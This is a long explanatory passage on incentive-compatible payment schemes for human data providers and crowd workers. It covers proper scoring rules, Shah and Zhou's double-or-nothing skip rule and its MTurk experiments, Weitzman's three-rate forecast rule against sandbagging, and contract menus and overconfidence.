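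Paying for many questions also helps. A provider who is 70 percent sure of each of 100 gold questions and reports honestly earns $79 on average under the quadratic rule, with a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of less than $2. Someone who thinks about the week's total therefore faces very little risk. The problem is greater when a developer puts a large sum on one question chosen at random, or when a provider treats every question as a separate gamble.

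### Paying with a chance at a prize

Hossain and Okui (2013), in *The Binarized Scoring Rule*, turned the idea of paying in chances into a general method. The *binarized rule* has only two possible payments, a fixed prize or a smaller amount, which can be nothing. With a prize of $8, it could work as follows:

1. The provider chooses a response and says she is 70 percent sure.
2. The developer checks the answer key and works out her squared error, which is 0.3² = 0.09 if she is right and 0.7² = 0.49 if she is wrong.
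3. A computer picks a random number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely.
4. She wins the $8 if the random number is larger than her error, and otherwise gets nothing.

If the computer picks 0.37, she wins if her answer was right and loses if it was wrong. Before the draw, she has a 91 percent chance of winning if she was right and a 51 percent chance if she was wrong. These numbers match the payments from the quadratic rule, with percentage points in place of cents. Someone who is 70 percent sure has a 79 percent chance of winning if she reports 70 percent, 78 percent if she reports 80 percent, and 70 percent if she claims certainty.

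Her attitude to risk no longer matters, because every report has the same two possible outcomes and changes only their chances. She should prefer a 79 percent chance of getting $8 to a 78 percent chance. But the binarized rule doesn't increase the penalty for small exaggerations. Exaggerating by ten points still lowers her chance of winning by one percentage point, which is worth 8 cents on average with an $8 prize.

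The argument also works only if she combines two kinds of uncertainty, her doubt about the answer and the computer's random draw, into one overall chance of winning. A related method, the *multiple price list*, avoids this. The provider sees 100 rows, each offering a choice between $8 if her answer is right and a lottery ticket that could win $8. The ticket's chance of winning is 1 percent in the first row, 2 percent in the second, and so on. She names the row after which she prefers the ticket, and the developer then picks a row at random and gives her what she chose there.

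If she is 70 percent sure but says 80, she keeps betting on her answer in rows 71 to 80, where the ticket would have been better. She can see that this is a mistake just by comparing the two options in each row. But it lowers her overall chance of winning by only about half a percentage point, because there is only a 10 percent chance that the developer picks one of those rows. Healy and Kagel note in *Testing Elicitation Mechanisms via Team Chat* that the list generally gives people about half as strong a reason to be exact as the binarized rule does.

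### What the theory assumes

Proper scoring rules reward honesty on the assumption that the provider already has a belief to report. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that people who compare model outputs often have no settled opinion and form one on the spot. For 18.6 percent of prompts in a dataset they studied, removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on whether content was harmful. A provider who has no stable view of which response is better may have no stable probability to report either. Providers are more likely to have a belief to report on questions of fact, such as whether a tax deduction applies.

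Even then, her belief can change if she does more work. Suppose three minutes of checking would raise a provider's confidence from 70 to 90 percent. Under the quadratic rule, her expected pay would rise from 79 to 91 cents. If she is paid by the item and could earn $60 an hour on other items, checking would lose her $3 in earnings, so she won't do it for an extra 12 cents. *Binary Scoring Rules that Incentivize Precision* (Neyman, Noarov and Weinberg, 2021) shows that proper rules differ in how strongly they encourage people to refine their beliefs. *Optimization of Scoring Rules* (Hartline, Li and colleagues, 2020) finds that in simple cases, the best rule for getting people to gather information and report it honestly is a single bet. That gives a developer another reason to consider offering a choice between a certain payment and a dollar for being right.

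The theory also assumes that the answer key is correct. A provider is paid for predicting whether the key will agree with her, so if she suspects random errors in the key, her expected pay is highest if she reports less confidence than she has in her answer.

Finally, the provider must have no other stake in the outcome. She might, for example, earn a separate bonus when her gold answers are right. If she is risk-averse, she could then understate her confidence as insurance, because a lower report pays more when she is wrong and misses the bonus. The binarized rule doesn't solve this, and Hossain and Okui cite a proof that no scoring rule can if the developer doesn't know what she has at stake and how she values it. Charness, Gneezy and Rasocha (2021), in *Experimental methods*, discuss paying for either the action or the stated belief, chosen at random, so that one can't insure the other,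 but they don't consider it a perfect solution.

A provider may also care about what the developer does with her report. Boutilier shows that if the developer knows how much a decision is worth to her, it can restore honesty by deducting that amount from her pay whenever it makes that decision. In the review example, the developer would deduct 2 cents from the pay of every provider whose answer leads it to skip the second reviewer. If skipping were actually worth 3 cents to providers, they would still gain 1 cent from it, and under the quadratic rule anyone between 70 and 80 percent sure would report 80.

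Keeping the threshold secret weakens the incentive to exaggerate but doesn't remove it, since providers can guess roughly where the threshold is. Deductions would be harder to set when promotion or dismissal is at stake than for a routine review, because a developer can't easily find out how much each person values keeping the job.

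## Paying people to skip questions they are unsure of

A developer that only needs to know whether a provider is sure enough of an answer can let her skip the question instead of asking for a probability. The choice between a guaranteed 80 cents and a dollar for a right answer works this way, because the 80 cents is what she earns for clicking "I'm not sure". In *Double or Nothing*, Shah and Zhou (2016) worked out how to pay for skips when the developer scores several gold questions together. They began by observing that crowd workers usually earn money for each item they complete, so they answer even when they have little idea what is right.

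### How double or nothing works

The developer first picks a threshold *T*, the confidence above which it wants an answer. It then mixes *G* gold questions into the work and pays

maximum × *T*<sup>*G*</sup> × (one factor for each gold question, all multiplied together).

The factor is 1/*T* for a right answer, 1 for a skip and 0 for a wrong answer.

In Shah and Zhou's example, *T* is one half, there are three gold questions and the maximum bonus is 80 cents. The bonus starts at 80 × (½)³ = 10 cents. Each right answer doubles it, a skip leaves it unchanged, and a single wrong answer reduces it to zero.

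Suppose each question has several possible answers, and a provider thinks her best answers to the three gold questions are 90, 60 and 40 percent likely to be right.

| Questions she answers | Bonus if those answers are right | Chance that they are | Expected bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10¢ | 100% | 10¢ |
| The 90% question | 20¢ | 90% | 18¢ |
| The 90% and 60% questions | 40¢ | 54% | 21.6¢ |
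| All three | 80¢ | 21.6% | 17.3¢ |

She does best by answering the two questions she is more than 50 percent sure of and skipping the third. Answering a question with confidence *p* multiplies her expected bonus by *p*/*T*, which is 1.8, 1.2 and 0.8 for these three questions, so answering raises the expected bonus only when *p* is above *T*. She doesn't know which items are gold questions, so the same reasoning applies to every item.

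Shah and Zhou let the developer choose the confidence threshold, *T*. In a preference comparison it needs to be above 50 percent, because a rater's confidence is never lower than that. If a wrong answer does $5 of harm and a second reviewer costs $1, the developer should want answers only from people who are more than 80 percent sure, because below that the expected harm exceeds the cost of the review. With *T* at 80 percent and three gold questions, a bonus of up to 80 cents would start at 41 cents and grow by 25 percent with each right answer.

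### Why no other rule fits

Many payment rules would get people to skip at the right point. To choose among them, Shah and Zhou add a requirement they call the *no-free-lunch axiom*. A provider who answers at least one gold question but gets none right must receive the minimum possible pay. They prove that double or nothing is the only incentive-compatible rule that meets this requirement, even though the requirement no longer applies once a provider gets one answer right out of 20.

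The proof starts with a provider whose confidence is exactly *T*. Answering and skipping must be worth the same to her, since otherwise someone slightly above or below the threshold would make the wrong choice. So, for any given results on the other gold questions,

*T* × (pay if right) + (1 − *T*) × (pay if wrong) = pay if skipped.

This must hold for every combination of results on the other questions, not just on average, because the rule has to work however confident she is about those questions. Imbalances in different combinations can't cancel each other out at every level of confidence.

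Suppose she gets one gold question wrong and skips the rest. By the axiom she earns the minimum, which we can call zero. If she answers one of the skipped questions instead, the right-hand side of the equation is zero, so the left-hand side must be too. No payment can be below the minimum, so both payments on the left are zero, and she earns no bonus even if that answer is right. Repeating the argument for each remaining question shows that one wrong answer always reduces the bonus to zero.

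If she has no wrong answers so far, "pay if wrong" is therefore zero, and the equation becomes

pay if right = (pay if skipped) ÷ *T*.

Each right answer must multiply the bonus by 1/*T*. A perfect score earns the maximum bonus, so the bonus must start at the maximum times *T*<sup>*G*</sup>.

Without the axiom, a developer could use an *additive rule*, which is also incentive compatible. It divides the maximum bonus equally among the gold questions and pays a full share for a right answer, *T* of a share for a skip and nothing for a wrong answer. In the 80-cent example, someone who guesses on three two-way questions expects 40 cents under the additive rule and 10 cents under double or nothing. Each additional gold question halves the guesser's expected bonus under double or nothing but doesn't change it under the additive rule. Shah and Zhou also prove that no incentive-compatible rule with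 the same maximum pays random guessers less than double or nothing does.

### Paying people who skip everything

Double or nothing still pays 10 cents to someone who skips all three gold questions. A developer might want to pay nothing unless at least one gold answer is right, but Shah and Zhou show that no incentive-compatible rule can do this. If skipping everything earns nothing, a provider who knows none of the answers should guess, because a guess might earn something.

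The problem remains even if every provider is sure of at least one answer, because a provider can't tell whether that question is a gold question and so has a reason to guess on others in case it isn't. The stricter requirement works only if every question is a gold question and every provider is sure of at least one answer, and in that case the developer already knows all the answers.

The developer can make the payment for skipping everything very small by using more gold questions. If the threshold is 80 percent, that payment is 51 percent of the maximum with three gold questions and about 1 percent with 20.

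### Several levels of confidence

Shah and Zhou extend the rule to providers who mark each answer "moderately sure" or "absolutely sure". In one of their experiments, which asked workers to identify dog breeds, each gold question multiplied the bonus by one of these factors:

| Response | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Absolutely sure | 2 | 0 |
| Moderately sure | 1.66 | 0.67 |
| Skipped | 1 | 1 |

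Someone who is 60 percent sure of an answer does better to say "moderately sure", which multiplies her expected bonus by about 1.26, than "absolutely sure", which multiplies it by 1.2. With these factors, people maximize their expected bonus by skipping questions when they are less than about 33 percent sure and saying "absolutely sure" when they are more than about 66 percent sure.

This version is also unique, under a weaker axiom that applies only when a provider marks all her gold answers "absolutely sure" and gets them all wrong. A wrong answer at the top level still erases the bonus, but one at the middle level only reduces it. A developer can add more levels, but Shah and Zhou warn that people then take longer to choose and answer less consistently, which is also why they prefer a few levels to exact probabilities.

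### Approving more than one answer

A provider who can't pick one answer may still be able to rule some out. In *Approval Voting and Incentives in Crowdsourcing*, Shah, Zhou and Peres (2015) let people select every answer that might be right. In their example, one worker thinks a photo shows a cheetah or a leopard, and another thinks it shows a cheetah or a jaguar. If each has to pick one animal, they may say "leopard" and "jaguar". If both can select two, "cheetah" wins with two votes.

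Their rule starts from the maximum bonus and cuts it by a fixed fraction *ρ* (rho) for every answer beyond the first that a provider selects on a gold question. If the provider leaves out the right answer on any gold question, the bonus is zero. Suppose *ρ* is 20 percent, the maximum bonus is a dollar, and there is one gold question. A provider thinks there is a 70 percent chance that the animal is a cheetah, a 25 percent chance that it is a leopard, and a 5 percent chance that it is a jaguar.

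| Selection | Bonus if it includes the right answer | Expected bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Cheetah | $1.00 | 70¢ |
| Cheetah, leopard | 80¢ | 76¢ |
| Cheetah, leopard, jaguar | 64¢ | 64¢ |

She leaves out the jaguar although she thinks it possible. Shah and colleagues prove that no rule can get people to select every answer they consider possible, because some answers are too unlikely to be worth paying for. Their rule achieves this only if people treat any chance smaller than *ρ* as zero. For everyone else, it rewards adding answers in order of likelihood until the next one would contribute less than a fraction *ρ* of the selection's total probability. It is the only incentive-compatible rule for that goal that also satisfies a version of the no-free-lunch axiom.

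When there are only two possible answers, approving both is the same as skipping, so the rule adds nothing for ordinary preference comparisons. It could help when a provider picks the best of five responses or identifies the step of a calculation that contains the error.

### The Mechanical Turk experiments

Shah and Zhou tested their rules on MTurk in 2013 with nine tasks. For each task, 35 workers had to answer every question and earned a fixed bonus for each gold question they got right. Another 35 could skip questions and earned bonuses under the double-or-nothing rule, and 35 more used the version with two confidence levels. This made 945 completed tasks in total. All the workers also earned a few cents for taking part.

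| Task | Items | Gold questions | Ordinary bonus per right gold answer | Skip version: threshold | Skip version: largest bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spot the Golden Gate Bridge | 21 | 3 | 5¢ | 67% | 20¢ |
| Copy license plates | 18 | 4 | 10¢ | 33% | 50¢ |
| Name dog breeds | 85 | 7 | 8¢ | 50% | $1.00 |
| Identify heads of countries | 20 | 4 | 2.5¢ | 33% | 20¢ |
| Match flags to continents | 126 | 8 | 4¢ | 50% | 51¢ |
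| Identify textures | 24 | 4 | 10¢ | 50% | 50¢ |
| Copy a blurry film certificate | 11 | 2 | 20¢ | 33% | 50¢ |
| Copy a blurry play script | 12 | 2 | 20¢ | 33% | 50¢ |
| Transcribe audio clips | 10 | 2 | 20¢ | 33% | 50¢ |

An earlier version of the paper, *Double or Nothing* (Shah and Zhou, 2014), reports that in the bridge task, workers who could skip got 7 percent of the photos they attempted wrong, compared with 23 percent for those who had to answer them all. Average pay and time were almost the same. Across the nine tasks, error rates on attempted items were much lower with skipping. They fell in between when workers reported confidence levels, and workers were right more often when they claimed more confidence. The new rules cost about as much as ordinary pay, and less in most tasks.

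People were free to skip the hard items, so a lower error rate on the items they attempted is expected. Shah and Zhou therefore also compared majority votes on the five multiple-choice tasks, using random groups of 3 to 11 workers. Groups that could skip were usually more accurate, and in many cases made half as many errors or fewer.

These results don't show that the payment rule caused the improvement. A reviewer for NIPS, a machine learning conference, pointed out that the workers had both a skip button and a new payment rule, and thought the button was the more likely explanation. A fair test would give everyone the skip button and change only the pay. Shah and Zhou replied that they had made such a comparison in three other experiments, which appear to be the ones on approval voting.

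In those experiments, Shah and colleagues asked workers to identify languages, animals or textures, with more than 200 workers in each experiment. Workers could select as many answers as they liked, and were randomly assigned to either a fixed bonus or the approval rule. The number of answers people selected and how often they were right differed significantly between the groups in all three experiments, with *p*-values from 0.00003 to 0.006. Pay therefore probably affected behavior, but the test doesn't show that the approval rule made people more accurate. The test also treated each worker's answers as independent, although one person's answers tend to resemble each other, so the *p*-values are probably too small.

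No group in either set of experiments used the simpler additive rule that pays for skips, so we can't tell from the results whether double or nothing works better. The workers also did short tasks for cents, and those in the nine tasks all had approval rates of at least 95 percent. Shah and Zhou expect their rule to do even better with less reliable workers, because it pays guessers so little, but they didn't test this. They also didn't test the rule with specialists or on preference comparisons.

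Shah and Zhou call the experiments preliminary. They didn't expect people to master the rule in a few minutes, and they didn't expect moderately different bonuses to change the results much. That supports the reviewer's suspicion that the exact formula mattered little. The instructions also warned workers that one wrong answer would reduce their bonus to zero, which could make them more careful even if they calculated nothing.

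### When one mistake costs everything

Double or nothing pays guessers little, but it can also underpay good providers. Suppose a developer offers up to $20 for a week's 20 gold questions and sets the threshold at 80 percent.

| Provider | Average bonus, double or nothing | Average bonus, additive rule |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | $20.00 | $20.00 |
| Answers everything, right 95% of the time | $7.17 | $19.00 |
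| Skips everything | $0.23 | $16.00 |
| Guesses everything | less than 1¢ | $10.00 |

Under double or nothing, the provider who is right 95 percent of the time has a 64 percent chance of making at least one mistake and earning nothing, whereas under the additive rule each mistake costs her a dollar. To give her the same $19 average as the additive rule, the developer would have to raise the double-or-nothing maximum to about $53, and she would still earn nothing in nearly two weeks out of three.

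The developer's mistakes have the same effect. If 2 percent of the answer keys are wrong, a provider who is always right has a 33 percent chance of losing her whole bonus. Under the additive rule she would lose 40 cents on average.

The additive rule also has a serious weakness, because someone who skips everything earns $16, only $3 less than the very good provider. The developer could subtract 80 cents per gold question, so that a right answer earns 20 cents, a skip earns nothing and a wrong answer costs 80 cents. Shah and Zhou rule this out because crowdsourcing platforms don't allow fines, though a bonus fund would get around that. The developer could also stop giving work to people who skip nearly everything.

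Shah and Zhou reply that each task takes minutes and is worth cents, and that workers do tens or hundreds of tasks a day, so good and bad luck soon even out. This is reasonable if the developer settles the bonus often, for example by applying double or nothing to three gold questions at a time and adding up the results. The 95 percent provider would then win about 86 percent of her bonuses, which makes her pay steadier. But someone who skipped every question would also earn more, again collecting 51 percent of the maximum.

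### Risk, linked questions and leaks

Providers who dislike risk will skip too often. If a provider values money in proportion to its square root, answering multiplies the expected value of her bonus by *p*/√*T* instead of *p*/*T*. With a threshold of 80 percent, she will skip unless she is at least 89 percent sure, no matter how many gold questions determine the bonus. Under the additive rule with 20 gold questions, the risk largely averages out, and she will answer once she is slightly more than 80 percent sure.

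Shah and Zhou show how to correct double or nothing, but the developer must know exactly how each provider values money. For the square-root provider in the 80-cent example, the bonus would start at 1.25 cents and quadruple with each right answer. With that same bonus, a provider who cared only about average pay would answer whenever she was more than 25 percent sure.

Another NIPS reviewer doubted the assumption that a provider's chances of being right on different questions are independent. Shah and Zhou called it a simplification and noted that their uniqueness proof doesn't need it, but the incentive to skip does depend on it. Suppose the threshold is two thirds, and all three gold questions depend on one point of tax law that a provider is 60 percent sure she understands. She is below the threshold, so she should skip all three. Under double or nothing, skipping would earn her 30 percent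 of the maximum, but answering would give her a 60 percent chance of the full amount, because her answers will be right or wrong together. She therefore does better by answering. Under the additive rule, she would still do best by skipping, which would earn 67 percent of the maximum, compared with an average of 60 percent for answering.

A reviewer also worried that a provider who gets a bonus of zero learns that she got a gold question wrong, which could help providers who cheat together identify the gold questions. Shah and Zhou answered that every incentive-compatible rule reveals how many gold questions a provider got right. That isn't true of their own rule, which pays zero whether she made one mistake or ten. The additive rule usually reveals more, because different numbers of right answers and skips lead to different totals. Shah and Zhou added that there was little known evidence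 of workers cheating together, but the worker who posted the gumball answer on a forum shows that the risk is real. A developer can reduce the risk under either rule by combining many tasks into one payment.

### Losing the hardest items

Both rules encourage people to skip difficult items, which may be the ones the developer most needs judged. Suppose a provider has 1,000 comparisons about medicines. She is 95 percent sure of 700 of them and 65 percent sure of the other 300, and her confidence is accurate. If she answers everything, 14 percent of her answers will be wrong. With a threshold of 80 percent, she skips the 300 hard comparisons, and only 5 percent of her answers are wrong. But the developer loses 195 correct judgments along with 105 mistakes, and a reward model trained on the rest will learn only from easy cases.

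The skipped answers would have been more useful combined than alone. If five people who are each right 65 percent of the time judge the same comparison independently, the majority will be right about 76 percent of the time. Skipping therefore improves a majority vote most when people are either certain or guessing. In their reply to the reviewers, Shah and Zhou reported results from simulated votes by five people who skipped whenever they were less than 75 percent sure. Skipping reduced errors by 86 percent when each answer was equally likely to be certain or a coin flip, but by only 9 percent when confidence was spread evenly between 50 and 100 percent.

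Shah and Zhou suggest treating an item that many people skip as difficult and sending it to an expert or to more workers. The developer should budget for this, because skipped items will be more expensive to judge. A developer that can't afford experts can ask for confidence levels, which lose fewer answers than a plain skip button. In the bridge task's skip version, answering paid better than skipping only for workers who were more than 67 percent confident. In the version with two confidence levels, workers only had to be more than about 56 percent confident to earn more by giving an answer and marking it "moderately sure" than by skipping.

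## Paying people to predict their own performance or choose their own contract

If a developer asks a provider, before she starts, to predict how many of 20 questions she will get right, she can make a low forecast come true by doing badly on purpose. She can't do this when she reports how sure she is of an answer she has already chosen, because she can no longer affect whether it is right.

### Why paying only for accuracy backfires

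Suppose a developer pays a provider $20 for exactly forecasting her own score on a 20-question test, and deducts $1 for each question the forecast is off by. If she has an 80 percent chance of getting each question right, she could forecast 16 and do her best. Her score would differ from 16 by an average of 1.4 questions, so she would expect to earn about $18.60. But she could instead forecast zero, leave every answer blank and collect the full $20. This is *sandbagging*, or performing worse than one can, in this case to match a low forecast.

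Requiring an answer to every question barely helps. If each question has two possible answers, a worker can forecast 10 correct answers, click at random and expect to earn about $18.24, less than 40 cents below what she would earn by doing the work.

Proper scoring rules don't solve this problem, because they assume that a prediction can't influence the outcome (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023, *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*). Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009) warn that if a company's staff can bet on whether a product will be released successfully, some may gain by sabotaging it. The same paper describes proper rules that don't reward sabotage, but such rules can be expensive. When *n* people forecast an outcome they can influence, preventing sabotage may cost up to *n* times as much, according to *Belief Elicitation from Agents with Competing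 Incentives* (2023). If five providers forecast whether their shared batch of work will pass inspection, the developer might have to pay five times the usual bonus.

A forecast can also change the result without any cheating. Someone who has predicted a score of 18 may work harder than if she had predicted 14, so either forecast could come true. Oesterheld and colleagues call a prediction a *fixed point* if the forecaster still believes it after making it. They show that the report with the highest expected score is generally not a fixed point, and in their simulations it was often off by more than 5 to 10 percent. For yes-or-no outcomes, a developer can choose a scoring rule that brings the best report arbitrarily close to a fixed point, provided the forecaster's influence on the outcome is limited. No rule can do this when there are more than two possible outcomes, as with a 20-question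 test, which has 21 possible scores.

### Paying for the forecast and the score together

Soviet factory managers also had a reason to forecast low. They earned bonuses for beating a production target, so they tried to convince planners that they could produce very little. *The new Soviet incentive model* (Weitzman, 1976) analyzes a 1971 reform that let each factory choose its own target and based the bonus on both the target and the output.

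Applied to a test, the rule pays a provider *β* (beta) for each point she forecasts. She also earns *α* (alpha) for each point she scores above the forecast, or loses *γ* (gamma) for each point she falls short, where

0 < *α* < *β* < *γ*.

Suppose a developer uses it for a week's 100 gold questions, with *α* at 10 cents, *β* at 20 cents and *γ* at 30 cents. The table shows what a provider earns for different forecasts and scores.

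| Forecast | Pay for a score of 60 | Pay for a score of 70 | Pay for a score of 75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $6.00 | $7.00 | $7.50 |
| 60 | $12.00 | $13.00 | $13.50 |
| 70 | $11.00 | $14.00 | $14.50 |
| 75 | $10.50 | $13.50 | $15.00 |
| 80 | $10.00 | $13.00 | $14.50 |

A provider who is sure of scoring 70 does best by forecasting 70. If she then tries harder and scores 75, she earns another 50 cents, but she would have earned a dollar more if she had forecast 75. Forecasting 60 and deliberately scoring 60 would earn her only $12.

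The rule is the same as paying *β* for every right answer and then deducting for inaccuracy, at *β* − *α* for each right answer above the forecast and *γ* − *β* for each one short of it. Both deductions are 10 cents in this example. Sandbagging fails because a deliberate mistake loses the provider 20 cents and saves her at most 10. If the deduction were larger than the pay for a right answer, she would stop trying once she reached her forecast.

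A similar scheme appeared in sales management. *Salesforce Incentives, Market Information, and Production/Inventory Planning* (Chen, 2005) explains that when a company sets quotas from its salespeople's own forecasts, they forecast as little as they can. In 1978 Jacob Gonik described how IBM's Brazilian operation dealt with this by using the three-rate rule. Gonik reported that it worked well, but he had designed it himself. Weitzman thought the Soviet version clever but had only scattered reports of its use, including some that factories had trouble understanding it.

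### What an unsure provider should forecast

Few people know exactly how they will score. Suppose a provider is thinking of raising her forecast from *F* to *F* + 1. If she scores more than *F*, the change earns her *β* − *α*, because a point that would have paid *α* now pays *β*. If she scores *F* or less, the change costs her *γ* − *β*, because she gains *β* for the higher forecast but loses *γ* for missing it. If *q* is the probability that she scores *F* or less, she breaks even when

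(1 − *q*)(*β* − *α*) = *q*(*γ* − *β*),

which gives

*q* = (*β* − *α*) ÷ (*γ* − *α*).

She should therefore raise her forecast until her chance of scoring at or below it reaches *q*. This forecast is a *quantile* of the scores she expects. With rates of 10, 20 and 30 cents, *q* is one half, so she reports her median, the score she thinks she is as likely to exceed as to fall short of. If the developer raises *γ* to 50 cents, *q* falls to one quarter and she gives a lower forecast.

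For example, a provider might think she has a 40 percent chance of scoring 70, a 20 percent chance each of scoring 65 or 75, and a 10 percent chance each of scoring 60 or 80. Her expected pay would be:

| Forecast | Expected pay with *γ* at 30¢ | Expected pay with *γ* at 50¢ |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | $13.00 | $13.00 |
| 65 | $13.40 | $13.30 |
| 70 | $13.60 | $13.20 |
| 75 | $13.40 | $12.30 |
| 80 | $13.00 | $11.00 |

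The developer can choose the rates to suit its needs. Weitzman recommends setting *β* in proportion to the value of a unit promised in advance, *α* to the value of an unexpected extra unit, and *γ* to the cost of an unexpected shortfall. A developer that would have to find emergency reviewers whenever a provider fell short should therefore set a high *γ* and expect cautious forecasts.

A high *γ* also changes how people work. If getting one more answer right takes extra effort that a provider would make for less than *γ*, she will make it to reach her forecast. The forecast then becomes a commitment that the developer can plan around, but it depends on her diligence as well as her skill. She might also reach it by consulting a chatbot.

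### When the forecast affects more than the bonus

Factory managers and salespeople wanted low targets, but providers often gain by sounding skilled. In the example with *γ* at 30 cents, a provider who forecasts 80 instead of 70 loses only 60 cents on average, far less than she could gain by getting onto a better-paid project.

Smaller rewards also distort the forecast. If each extra point she forecasts is worth *k* cents to her in future work, she will choose the quantile (*β* + *k* − *α*) ÷ (*γ* − *α*). When *k* is 5 cents, the quantile rises from one half to three quarters, and she forecasts 75. Once *k* exceeds *γ* − *β*, or 10 cents here, she does best by forecasting 100. The developer can avoid this by using forecasts to decide whom to test and only the scores to decide whom to promote.

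If the developer uses scores to set future targets, providers also have a reason to hold back, because a high score this week could bring a stricter pass mark next week. Weitzman calls this the *ratchet principle*, and notes that the three-rate rule doesn't remove the problem. The Soviet planners meant to fix the rates for five years at a time, so that good results would take longer to affect a factory's targets. A developer could similarly promise to keep its rates and pass marks unchanged for a whole project.

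As with the quadratic rule, providers who dislike risk will give lower figures than the formula predicts. *Risk Preferences in Participative Budgeting* (1992) cites preliminary evidence that workers who dislike risk set themselves easier targets.

A developer that doesn't need a forecast can avoid these problems by paying a fixed amount for each right answer. Jensen (2003), writing about company budgets, argues that purely linear pay gives people no reason to lie or withhold information. Weitzman's reason for asking for forecasts is that planners need to know in advance who will produce what. This reason applies to a developer choosing who should judge next week's tax questions, but not to one that already has enough scores for each provider.

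### Letting providers choose how they are paid

A developer can also learn about providers' skill by offering a choice of contracts. Suppose it offers either a flat $20 for judging a batch of comparisons, or $2.50 for each right answer on ten gold questions hidden in the batch. Both contracts pay the same for eight right answers, so someone who cares only about average pay will choose the piece rate only if she expects to get more than 80 percent right. Someone who guesses on two-way questions would average $12.50 at the piece rate, so she would earn $7.50 less than the flat fee, on average, by posing as an expert.

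More contracts reveal more. The table shows average pay under a menu of three.

| Right answers expected | $20 flat | $13 plus $1 per right answer | $4 plus $2 per right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | $20 | $19 | $16 |
| 8 | $20 | $21 | $20 |
| 10 | $20 | $23 | $24 |

People who expect fewer than seven right answers do best with flat pay, those who expect between seven and nine with the $1 rate, and those who expect more than nine with the $2 rate. The three-rate rule is also a menu of contracts, because people choose how they are paid by making a forecast.

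Chen calculated how much a company would earn under each method if its salespeople knew more about demand than it did. The company earned more with a menu of straight-line contracts, like the three above, than with Gonik's scheme. Chen suggests this is because Gonik's scheme can't get people to work harder in some markets than in others. In Chen's model, effort under that scheme depends only on *β*, which is the same for everyone, while a menu can offer different rates. For a developer, the drawback of a menu is that people who choose flat pay earn nothing extra for being careful, so their gold scores may understate their skill.

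### Who chooses the piece rate

People who dislike risk need to be more confident before they choose the piece rate. As with payments for skipping, the effect is smaller when the developer adds up the pay for many questions. A provider who values money by its square root should take the ten-question contract if she has more than about an 80.5 percent chance of getting each question right, but she would need to be 89 percent sure to choose a single gold question worth $25 over the flat $20.

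Studies disagree on how much people's attitudes to risk affect their choices about pay. Cadsby, Song and Tapon, in *The Effects of Compensation Schemes on Self-Selection and Work Productivity*, found that people in a laboratory chose between fixed and performance pay based partly on how well they performed and partly on their attitude to risk. Protte (2025), in *Explaining Apparently Inaccurate Self-assessments of Relative Performance*, had people vote on whether to award a bonus by test results or by lottery. The scores they expected significantly affected their votes, but their attitudes to risk did not.

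People who sincerely misjudge their own accuracy also choose the wrong contract. Someone who is right 70 percent of the time but believes she is right 90 percent of the time will choose the piece rate, expecting to average $22.50, but will average $17.50. Someone who is right 90 percent of the time but believes she is right 75 percent of the time will take the flat $20, although she could have averaged $22.50. If the developer gives specialist work to people who choose the piece rate, it will hire the weaker of these two providers.

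This matters for fairness if one group is more confident than another at the same level of skill. In an experiment by Mara Ewers and Florian Zimmermann, women were roughly 30 percentage points less likely than men to report an above-average quiz score, after adjusting for how well they had done. Another experiment, by Jean-Pierre Benoît, Juan Dubra and Giorgia Romagnoli, found no significant difference between men and women when 536 students estimated their chances of finishing in the top half, but men's estimates were about 3 points higher when the same students estimated their chances on single questions. The size of the gap seems to depend on the question and the setting. A developer can limit the harm by including the same gold questions in everyone's work and assigning jobs by score, whichever contract people choose.

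### The wish to bet on oneself

In Protte's experiment, nearly three quarters of people voted to award the bonus to the top half of test-takers instead of holding a lottery with the same overall odds. The votes don't prove overconfidence, even though only half can finish in the top half. Suppose three quarters of people do well on some sample questions, and two thirds of them, but nobody else, will finish in the top half. Everyone who did well then has a 67 percent chance of winning the bonus through the test and is right to prefer it to a 50 percent lottery.

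People may also prefer to win through their own ability, which psychologists call a *preference for control*. Some people who voted for the test in Protte's experiment gave this reason. *Belief Elicitation When More Than Money Matters* (Benoît, Dubra and Romagnoli, 2020) measured how much this preference distorts reported beliefs when a payment rule is incentive compatible in money.

In one experiment, 610 students in Amsterdam and Munich memorized strings of numbers, then tried three sample logic questions and estimated their chances of finishing in the top half on a logic quiz. For half the students, the payment worked much like the multiple price list, so a higher estimate made it more likely that their pay would depend on finishing in the top half rather than on a lottery.

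For the other students, the researchers replaced that lottery with a bet on the memory task, adjusted to give the same odds. A student who cared only about money should have given the same estimate in both versions. But only in the original version could she exaggerate to increase the share of her bets that depended on her own ability.

The average estimate was 64.2 percent in the lottery version and 54.5 percent in the memory version. Benoît and colleagues interpret the gap by assuming that a prize won through ability is worth a fraction *C* more than the same prize won by luck. In the lottery version, someone who believes her chance is *π* then does best by reporting *π*(1 + *C*). In the memory version, *C* raises the value of both bets equally, so she does best by reporting *π*. Dividing 64.2 by 54.5 gives about 1.18, which implies a *C* of about 18 percent.

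If everyone judged their chances correctly, the average would be 50 percent. The lottery version therefore showed 14.2 points of apparent overconfidence. In the memory version, 9.7 of those points, or 68 percent, disappeared. The researchers consider 68 percent a minimum for the share due to motives other than money, because some students may have exaggerated in both versions to look good.

The figure holds only if winning a bet on the quiz was as satisfying as winning one on the memory task. The researchers also excluded 74 students whose memory task scores were too low for the odds to be adjusted. Including them reduced the gap from 9.7 points to about 7.6, after adjusting for other differences between the students.

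The effect was much smaller for single questions. The same students saw each of five questions for 15 seconds and estimated their chance of answering it correctly when given more time. Their average estimate was 54.2 percent with the lottery and 51.5 percent with the memory task, but they got only 42.9 percent right. Here the preference for control explains about a quarter of the overestimate, and most of the rest may be honest error. The students may have been tired by then, but the 18 percent figure seems to apply better to forecasts of overall performance than to confidence in one answer.

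If it did apply to a choice of contracts, a provider would value $2.50 earned for a right answer as much as about $2.94 of flat pay. She would then choose the piece rate if she expected to get more than 68 percent of her answers right, instead of more than 80 percent. The effect may be larger for people who consider themselves experts. Benoît and colleagues describe earlier experiments by Chip Heath and Amos Tversky in which people preferred to bet on their own answers in fields they felt they knew. In one case, they lost as much as 15 percent of their earnings by doing so.

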